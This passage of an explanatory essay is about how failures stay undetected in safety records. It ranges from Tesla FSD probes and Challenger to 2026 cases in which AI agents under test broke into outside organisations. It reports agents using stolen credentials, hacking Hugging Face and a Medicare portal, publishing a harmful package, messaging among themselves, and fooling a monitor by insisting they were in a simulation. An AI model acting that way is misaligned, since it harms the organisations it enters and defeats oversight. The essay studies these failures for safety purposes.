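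That crash became part of an investigation into how FSD handles glare, dust and fog. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage. The agency had found nine crashes. In those it reviewed, FSD had either not recognized the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine. It also described limits in how it stored and labeled data, which NHTSA believed "could have led to under-reporting", according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

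The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which it would need to calculate crash rates itself. It asked why Tesla had changed the alert for poor visibility from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked about the accuracy of a post in which Tesla said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Tesla's claim is a proven-in-use argument in its simplest form. The fleet's miles include those that people drove themselves, and the miles driven in fog or glare help only if somebody identifies the failures that occurred during them. NHTSA set Tesla a deadline of 12 August.

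NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by cars using FSD, including running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation initially covered 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. NHTSA learned of most of the incidents through complaints. A Tesla that runs a red light without hitting anything doesn't deploy an airbag, so this kind of warning sign is never counted in a miles-per-crash figure. In October 2026 the agency was also considering a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis speeding in school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026) described this as a step before any formal investigation.

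NHTSA closed an inquiry into sudden, unexplained braking because of a "low demonstrated hazard", though it did not rule out a defect.

It is also hard to establish what the software was doing in newer crashes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes from partly redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

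## AI agents that entered outside systems: how long discovery took, 2026

NHTSA had to ask Tesla when the company first learned of each crash. In 2026 several AI developers themselves published the dates they learned that AI agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. The agents were built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The intrusions happened while a developer or an outside firm was testing or training a model, not while customers were using a product. Most of the agents were trying to win a hacking exercise and one was looking up statistics, but nobody had asked them to break into the organizations they entered.

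Discovery took from a few days to more than six months. In the only case where it took days, the victim raised the alarm.

### Dates and delays

Anthropic and Google gave only the month for some events, so the table uses ranges. The delays run from the earliest event in each case.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When the public learned | Delay until the developer knew | Delay until the public knew |
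|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 11 days | 7 days (12 for OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI's agent at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September, from the prime minister | up to 55 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic's models at three organizations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |
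| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | September, from Anthropic | 6 to 8 months | 7 to 9 months |
| Google's model at three companies | May | The testing firm, by late July | 18 September, from the press | 7 to 13 weeks | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Meta's model at one company | Not stated | The testing firm, by late July | 5 August, from the press and Meta | unknown | unknown |

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

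Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intruder on its own systems with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort warnings. The first of about 17,600 hostile actions came on 9 July and the last on 13 July, after the security team cut off access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. Its investigators had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the material, so they switched to a model they could run themselves.

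OpenAI learned of the attack from that announcement. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day.

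OpenAI discovered the July attack quickly, 11 days after the first hostile action, but its technical report of 26 August describes warnings that go back to May. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Other agents used six more exposed credentials that day to write to Hugging Face, though OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. Counting from 13 May, OpenAI took 68 days to learn that its agents were using other people's accounts to get into Hugging Face.

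The warnings became more serious in the weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

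An internal OpenAI team saw agents sending each other messages on 26 May, but in early July the managers in charge of responding to such incidents did not know this was happening or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's staff recorded several of these precursors, but the information, like the Lion Air captain's account of his flight, did not reach the people who most needed it.

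OpenAI also commissioned an outside inquiry from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents reasoned and worked together. About 1,200 agents had used the shared message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period began after both alerts, so the investigators could explain the attack but not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, and the public account of those warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

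### The Medicare portal and an email to a public inbox

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in and retrieved non-public files. They included aggregate statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

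Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted the company to search its logs of past evaluation and training runs, of which there were billions. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. The rest of the timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released by the Australian government on 23 November and summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare at 2:42 am on 10 September, using the agency's public address for reporting security problems. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

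The breach was announced 98 days after it happened. OpenAI took 55 days to document it and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the news then took 14 days to move through the government. About 44% of the delay therefore came after OpenAI knew of the breach.

OpenAI said it had spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. In that case, the Australian government's record for the portal would have stayed clean.

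Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. He said this had let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Medicare warning had taken 84 days. This is one case, reported by the company itself, but it suggests that much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

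### Anthropic found three cases in a day and missed a fourth

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, the step-by-step logs of what its Claude models had done. Anthropic started on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which models had entered real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. It told the organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

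In each exercise, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that had built the exercises. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

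One of the models also published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and the package ran on 15 outside systems. PyPI's security software removed it after about an hour, but no one traced it to Anthropic as a result. As with the blown fuses on the Therac-20, a safeguard dealt with the symptom without exposing the cause.

Anthropic's search took one day, so difficulty in finding the evidence does not explain why three months or more passed before the search began. A casual check would probably have missed the three cases, though, because they involved only 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Somebody who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the 6. To find them, somebody had to suspect that models were reaching the internet and search for signs of it.

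The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to choose which transcripts to examine, and the agent missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR that had not yet formally begun. The runs included a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It dated from January, so the earliest known intrusion was the last one Anthropic found. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* covered the announcement in September.

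Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious. It provides better evidence than the July search, but finding the four known cases is a weak test of how well it works. A search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

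Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' behavior, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. It said it had published quickly in July to inform people. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI spent 29 days checking before it warned anyone. Anthropic's approach served the victims better, since an organization can close a security hole before anyone has determined why the model exploited it.

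METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the terms of its work at OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

### Google and Meta heard from the testing firm

Irregular had also tested Google's and Meta's models. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real business. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it had notified all the affected developers in late July. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues were behind the Gemini case and the others. Anthropic's fourth case suggests that the problems in Irregular's test setups went back at least to January, about six months before anybody noticed.

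Google told the three companies and the US authorities about the intrusions, but did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal asked. It confirmed them on 18 September, seven to eight weeks after Irregular's warning. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google argued that the events did not merit disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Google's silence may have done little practical harm, since Irregular was already fixing the fault and other developers had described it. But almost all precursors to accidents do no damage. If all four developers had followed Google's rule, the public would have known about far fewer of these cases, and Anthropic might not have started searching when it did.

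Meta's case became public on 5 August, when The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it. One of Meta's Muse Spark models had exploited a weakness in another company's system. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Irregular had told Meta about the intrusion and that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Neither this CNN report nor the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, gives the date of the intrusion, so they do not show how long discovery took.

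OpenAI's agents hacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May, and OpenAI had disclosed this by mid-September, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

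### What the developers had said about their records

OpenAI made the clearest public statement about its record on 28 July, when the Medicare breach was 40 days old and still undiscovered. Its security team documented the breach about two weeks later. In the statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack, and mentioned "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's exposed credentials. The statement was careful and may have been literally accurate even with hindsight, since the Medicare breach was a much smaller event, but the review had barely started. By 6 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents.

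Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing how the model behaved in tests. In September it said that earlier cards had described milder forms of the same behavior, such as a model searching for users' credentials, but that its checks before release had given no warning of anything this severe. Its testers had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic's July announcement had also listed only three of the four cases.

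No safety document that Google or Meta published between their models' intrusions and late July appears to discuss such intrusions, which is unsurprising if neither company knew of them. The period from late July to 18 September is more telling for Google, which by then knew what had happened but did not disclose it publicly.

### Days and months instead of years

Discovery was much faster than for Vioxx, which Merck sold for more than five years before withdrawing it, and faster than for the sepsis alert's missed cases, mainly because developers kept detailed logs. Anthropic could open a transcript from April and follow the model's actions one by one, whereas an AECL engineer visiting a hospital in 1985 had almost no record of what the Therac-25 had done. Anthropic could also rerun a model from a chosen point with altered evidence to see whether it would behave differently. Attribution,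 the hardest part of the Vioxx case, was easy once someone had the right transcript. Logs also let people detect a failure long after it happened, so the chance of detecting an old failure can rise when someone decides to search.

Anthropic's January case took six to eight months to discover, compared with the ten months between the Therac-25 overdose in Marietta and the day Fritz Hager reproduced the fault in Tyler. The 2026 delays are biased toward short ones, because an intrusion that began in January 2026 but won't be discovered until 2029 would be missing from the table. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

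The discoveries were also linked. Hugging Face's alarm helped OpenAI recognize its own part in the attack. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, and Irregular warned other developers within days of it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching for similar events, and Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing for METR. OpenAI's internal alert on 19 July might have led to the same discoveries without Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not stopped its evaluations after the first alert, and it had resumed them two days after the second.

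Four of the organizations that AI agents entered are known to have either noticed or missed the intrusion, and only Hugging Face noticed. It is a technology company with specialist security staff, and it faced thousands of hostile actions over several days. Australia's Medicare agency and the two organizations Anthropic reached faced much smaller intrusions. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a developer should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its agents have stayed within bounds.

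The searches also covered mainly testing and training, so they give little evidence about what agents do for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards in their products would have caught or blocked this behavior, and Anthropic tested the claim on its own cases. The filters it uses on one of its released models would have blocked the three intrusions it announced in July, and a separate filter for agents that write code would have blocked two of them. Anthropic also tried new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, but it would have missed the PyPI case because it also accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

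## The detection failures that recurred, and which could repeat with AI

False reassurance misled people in the older cases, much as it misled Anthropic's monitoring software. Hospital staff in Yakima believed AECL's estimate of the hazard, and FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms that had stopped working. The table compares all seven cases on seven problems that can keep a failure out of the record.

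| Problem | Therac-25 | Vioxx | 2003 alarms | 737 MAX | Sepsis alert | Autopilot | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instrument could not register the failure | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The harm looked like something common | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody pooled the reports in time | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| People dismissed reports because they thought failure impossible or harmless | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
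| Those who held the evidence stood to lose by it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The trigger was rare | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Confidence came from an earlier product with different protections | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |

"Partly" means that the problem explains some of the missed failures or some of the delay. The ratings are judgments, and some were close calls. For example, the AI agents are rated "no" on the first row because the developers' logs had captured the intrusions, although most of the organizations the agents entered noticed nothing.

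In six cases, the people who held the evidence stood to lose by it. This is the least informative row, because makers almost always hold the best evidence about their own products and lose money if that evidence looks bad. Seven safe products would probably get similar ratings.

The dismissal of reports is more telling. In five cases, somebody reported a problem and somebody else had a reason to think it was unreal or unimportant. The reasons were AECL's hazard figure, naproxen's supposed protection of the heart, alarms that had stayed silent, the FAA's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope, and the advice at OpenAI that a run could continue after an alert.

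This problem can reinforce itself. A clean record gives people grounds to doubt the next report, and a report they dismiss never enters the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff record one failure in ten during a product's first 10,000 uses, then grow confident and record only one in a hundred during the next 90,000. By the corrected rule of three, the first period provides as much evidence as 1,000 perfectly observed uses and the second only as much as 900, so a tenfold increase in total use has less than doubled the evidence.

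The heart attacks from Vioxx were frequent and needed no unusual trigger, so finding the hazard depended on comparing large groups of patients. The 2003 alarm fault, however, appeared only when events coincided with exact timing, and until that happened there was nothing to compare.

Some failures mattered in only one or two cases. Evaluators credited only the sepsis alert with conclusions that doctors had already reached. The 737 MAX was the only product that a regulator let stay in use despite forecasting more accidents in writing. Confidence carried over from an earlier product was a major cause only for the Therac-25 and the MAX.

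### Turner's incubation period

In 1978 the British sociologist Barry Turner used the term "incubation period" for the time in which a hazard develops unrecognized. He had started by studying public inquiries into three British disasters, including the 1966 collapse of a colliery waste tip onto a school in Aberfan, Wales.

*Barry Turner*, a review of his work, describes the stages by which he thought disasters develop. An organization begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During incubation, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the hazard, and disaster and rescue follow. Afterwards people revise their beliefs, usually with the help of an inquiry.

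Turner sorted the reasons for overlooking such events into four groups, and most have a counterpart in the seven cases.

- People hold mistaken assumptions, ignore complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a "decoy", a lesser problem that hides the larger one. AECL's engineers spent months on a switch in Hamilton while the software faults remained.
- Information gets lost in complicated situations. The Lion Air captain reported his disagreeing instruments but left out the runaway stabilizer.
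- Precautions are out of date, or people don't follow them.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst and play down a danger as it emerges.

The model fits the Therac-25 best. It fits the 2003 software fault badly because nobody knows of an earlier event that should have raised suspicion. It is also hard to use in practice, because any large organization will always have events that contradict its beliefs, and the model gives no way to tell in advance which ones matter.

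### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had let hot gas through. O-rings had been getting damaged for years, yet all 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight.

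The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that managers under schedule pressure had overridden engineers and broken rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started with the same view but changed her mind after studying the archives, which held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Vaughan (2004) describes how her view changed in *Theorizing disaster*.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers and engineers had repeated the same steps, launch after launch. They found O-ring damage, treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and classed it as an "acceptable risk". The first such decision set a numerical limit, and the next safe flight made the decision a precedent. Over time they accepted more and more damage, a process she called the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the final launch had produced the earlier analyses.

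The warnings were hard to read as they arrived. Some were mixed, because several flights without damage might follow a repair. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to come from an unusual circumstance. Once damage became frequent, it was seen as routine. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because losing a booster at sea was expensive, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings".

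NASA's review process made the problem look smaller. Before each launch, engineers at the lowest level spent a day arguing over thick packs of charts. At the top level, the review lasted ten minutes and covered two pages, which left out the contradictory data. Outside safety regulators rarely inspected and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers considered serious.

NASA and nearly everyone else involved knew about the damage. The Therac-25's operators likewise saw their machine pause dozens of times a day, and students in Chicago kept blowing fuses. In such cases people record the failures but no longer count them as failures.

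### Experiments on near misses

NASA's engineers worked under pressure from schedules and budgets, but *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) proposes a simpler reason why near misses mislead people. When luck prevents a failure, people judge the event a success and so feel safer. The paper distinguishes the risk people feel from the statistical risk they would calculate.

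Dillon and Tinsley ran an experiment in which participants controlled a rover in a simulated mission on Mars, and they reported the results with Peter Madsen, a business professor, in the Harvard Business Review in 2011. All participants saw data about failures and learned that a severe storm was 95% likely and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Only one group also read about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others, although both groups said the risk was 40%.

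The near-miss group did not lower its estimate of the risk but accepted the same risk more readily. Driving on because of a lower estimate would have been easier to defend. If the 40% figure was uncertain, safe passages through earlier storms were evidence that the true figure was lower, since three such passages would have had only a 22% chance if 40% was right. The experiment was a game in which nobody could lose a real spacecraft, so the size of the effect in an organization is uncertain. Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership explains some failures to learn from near misses, and that more basic psychological factors also play a part.

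Madsen studied records of in-flight problems from two decades of unmanned NASA missions. NASA was less likely to report near misses as such in periods when it put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). The science news site Hayadan reports that the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003, flew when NASA's rate of reported near misses was among its lowest. Foam had broken loose in the same way on at least seven earlier launches. A fall in reported near misses can therefore mean that a system has become safer or that the probability of detecting them has dropped.

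Counting only successes and losses can make a program with several near misses look more reliable than a healthy one with a single unusual failure, as *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, points out.

### Why the seven cases cannot give a rate

The table lists only cases where people had reason to think that the record had misled somebody, so it cannot show how often clean records mislead. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made this objection to accident research in general, in a passage that *Barry Turner* reprints. He wrote that investigators examine only systems that failed, "not the ones with the same characteristics that have not ...".

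Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 2% of products with clean records hide a serious hazard. If scattered reports occur with 90% of those products and 60% of the safe ones, finding scattered reports raises the chance of a hidden hazard only from 2% to 3%. If they occur with 50% and 10%, the chance rises to 9%. The seven cases give a rough idea of how often hazardous products have scattered reports. Estimating how often safe products have them would take a survey of safe products.

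In the archives, Vaughan found the words "acceptable risk" in charts for the boosters and other parts of the shuttle throughout the program, because NASA's procedure required engineers to use them for any risk that remained. More than 700 parts were in the same category of seriousness as the boosters. The phrase therefore could not have singled out the O-rings. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, was astonished to find it in the booster charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, but the commission had examined only those charts.

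### Silicone breast implants and a hazard that was not there

Silicone breast implants raised similar suspicions, but the evidence did not support the main fear, which was that they caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. American surgeons had used the implants since the 1960s, and by the early 1990s many women with them had reported illnesses affecting the whole body. The manufacturers held most of the safety data and faced lawsuits. In 1992 the FDA restricted the implants largely to clinical studies because the makers had not shown that the implants were safe.

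Many of the illnesses could have been coincidental. If a million American women had implants and about 1% of women have a connective tissue disease, about 10,000 would have both even if implants did not cause the disease. As with Vioxx, doctors could not tell by examining a patient whether the product had caused the illness.

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women with implants to 1,498 similar women without them. In 1994 they reported a relative risk of 1.06, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.97, so the study could not rule out a doubling. Larger studies followed, and in 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found no convincing evidence of a link. In 2000 Janowsky, Kupper and Hulka pooled the research and estimated a relative risk of 0.80 (0.62 to 1.04) for all definite connective tissue diseases combined, so any increase was probably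 small. The FDA approved silicone implants for general sale in 2006. Some later research has reported higher rates of particular diseases, although the FDA has disputed the methods of one prominent study.

Because of the false alarm, Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995, and most women who wanted silicone implants could not get them for 14 years. But the implants do carry risks. They can rupture, or the tissue around them can harden, and many women need further surgery. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link with a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, based on about 60 known cases among an estimated 5 to 10 million women. A few dozen cases stood out because this lymphoma is so rare in the breast, whereas arthritis is common enough that thousands of cases could have been coincidence.

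At least three problems in the table applied to both the implants and Vioxx. The illnesses were common, the makers stood to lose, and doctors had scattered reports but no early pooled comparison. Only comparing users with similar non-users distinguished the two products. Readers can use the table to identify records that deserve little trust, but not to tell which of those products are dangerous.

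### Allowing for hindsight

Turner warned against judging decision makers too harshly with knowledge they did not have. Vaughan found that the Challenger commission had made this mistake. Leon Ray, a NASA technician, wrote in a 1977 memo that making no change to the booster design was unacceptable, and he listed several fixes, which he later helped carry out. The commission reported that he had called the design itself unacceptable. In 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe". The word was an official category in NASA's ranking of failures, but outsiders read it as a cry of alarm.

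The same caution applies to the Boeing emails of 2016. They look damning partly because the House committee picked them out of about 600,000 pages. Nobody has counted how many similar worries in those pages came to nothing. Similarly, the significance of OpenAI's two alerts before the Hugging Face attack depends on how many other alerts its staff had rightly dismissed.

Other evidence is less open to this objection. The FAA's analysts wrote their forecast of 15 crashes before the second MAX crash. Michigan's test of the sepsis alert used scores that hospitals could have checked from the start. By April 2002, Merck's placebo-controlled trials, taken together, already showed a significant excess of deaths and cardiovascular events. In each case somebody had the means to find the hazard without hindsight. GE's engineers could also have disturbed the timing of the XA/21's code before the blackout,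 but they had much less reason to do so.

### How the same failures could arise with AI

Widespread use should make rare triggers easier to find in AI models than in the XA/21. GE's customers took years to accumulate three million hours of use. If a million people are using a model at any moment, they accumulate as much in three hours. Some of them also deliberately try strange inputs to get around the safeguards. But developers often replace a model within months, and the new version has no record of its own. Some harms also appear only after a model has been retired.

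A fault in a model is present for all its users at once. Ten companies that depend on the same model do not provide ten independent tests of it, and a failure can affect all of them before anyone has a warning from elsewhere. But the developer can also correct the fault for everyone at once, and it can pool all the records from its own service. Developers pool less information with each other. In 2026 one company's announcement prompted the next company's search, but Google told the public about its case only after a newspaper asked.

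Logs are the best reason to expect faster detection with AI, because developers can search them later and rerun a model, as Anthropic did. Logs help much less when the harm happens outside the conversation. A patient may act on bad medical advice after closing the chat, and code with a security hole may fail a year later in a customer's product. The transcript can look the same whether the advice was right or wrong. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer may receive no data at all. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a clean test record may not reflect how they behave in use.

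Many harms from AI resemble things that happen without it. Programmers already write faulty code, and people already make bad medical and financial decisions. If AI caused more of either, the increase would be as hard to see case by case as the extra heart attacks among people taking Vioxx. But developers can give a new model to a random half of their users first and compare the groups. A comparison of this kind finally exposed the risk from Vioxx, but it works only if the developer can observe the harm. As more people use AI, researchers outside the companies will also find it harder to recruit people who do not.

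Users see AI models make mistakes every day, so no developer can plausibly claim, as AECL did, that its product cannot fail. The greater risk is that people come to regard a kind of failure as harmless. For example, each of the milder incidents in Anthropic's system cards could have served as a precedent for accepting later ones, as O-ring damage did at NASA. Google judged a near miss by its outcome when it argued that its model had done no damage.

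AI developers have interests much like those of the earlier manufacturers. They own the logs, and outsiders see only what a company agrees to show them, as was the case for METR at OpenAI. But customers can keep their own records, which the developer doesn't control. Michigan's researchers could test the sepsis alert because their hospital held the patients' files.

Carrying over confidence from earlier systems is probably the failure that AI makes most likely. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an assessor infers that a new version of a model is safe because two earlier versions have run safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks. That inference is weaker if the new version also has new tools or permissions. When a model only answers questions, a person usually reads the answer before anything happens, but there may be no such check when the same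 model works as an agent. The reader's judgment contributed to the earlier safety record, just as the protective circuits contributed to the Therac-20's.

### What operating data must contain to count as evidence

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Researchers have recently tried to adapt safety cases to the most capable AI models, and some of their work specifies when operating data can support one.

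Lee and colleagues want the data to be recent, authentic and traceable to the version of the system that produced them. They also want developers to state in advance which changes will require them to recheck the evidence. The 112 studies they reviewed often fell short. At most 10% connected their safety claims to monitoring after release, and many compared a system with an older one without examining how safe the older one was.

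Being able to trace evidence to a version matters because old evidence loses value when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tried to calculate this loss. In their example, a self-driving car has operated safely in a city during winter, and an assessor wants to know whether its failure rate in summer is below 1 in 1,000 scenarios. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because hazardous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

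After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 90%, so they count for about as much as 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because the result also depends on how sure the assessor is that the two seasons are comparable. The calculation covers a change in driving conditions but not in the car's software. Software updates, which are routine for AI models, are left for future research.

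The data must also distinguish kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned maneuver or intervenes. Someone has to work out which choice was correct each time.

1. The car logs what the monitor received, what it decided, the software version and the driving conditions.
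2. If the monitor allowed the maneuver, later events usually show whether that was correct.
3. If it intervened, the maneuver never happened, so analysts have to simulate what would have followed.
4. The analysts then count needless interventions and missed dangers separately.

In one paper's illustration, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A cruder record would list only "four failures", although a missed danger is far more serious than a needless intervention. The paper found that such records can lead to "dangerously optimistic conclusions" even when assessors try to be cautious. It also assumed that analysts judge each decision correctly, which may not hold when the correct answer comes from a simulation. Sepsis alerts raise the same difficulty because they can change a patient's treatment.

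Accumulating enough uses is a smaller obstacle than detecting failures among them. In one example, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a requirement of between 46,861 and 51,882 uses without a failure, depending on the assumptions. A popular AI service can pass that number within minutes, but establishing that it handled all of them correctly would take far longer.

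*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for treating a system as safe because its developer could not find problems at release. The paper contrasts this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not merely because test flights didn't crash. It calls for evidence from every stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring in use and eventual retirement, and for an up-to-date log of hazards. One objection is that aircraft engineers understand their designs much better than developers understand their models, so AI may have to rely more on testing. If so, it matters even more how many failures the tests can detect.

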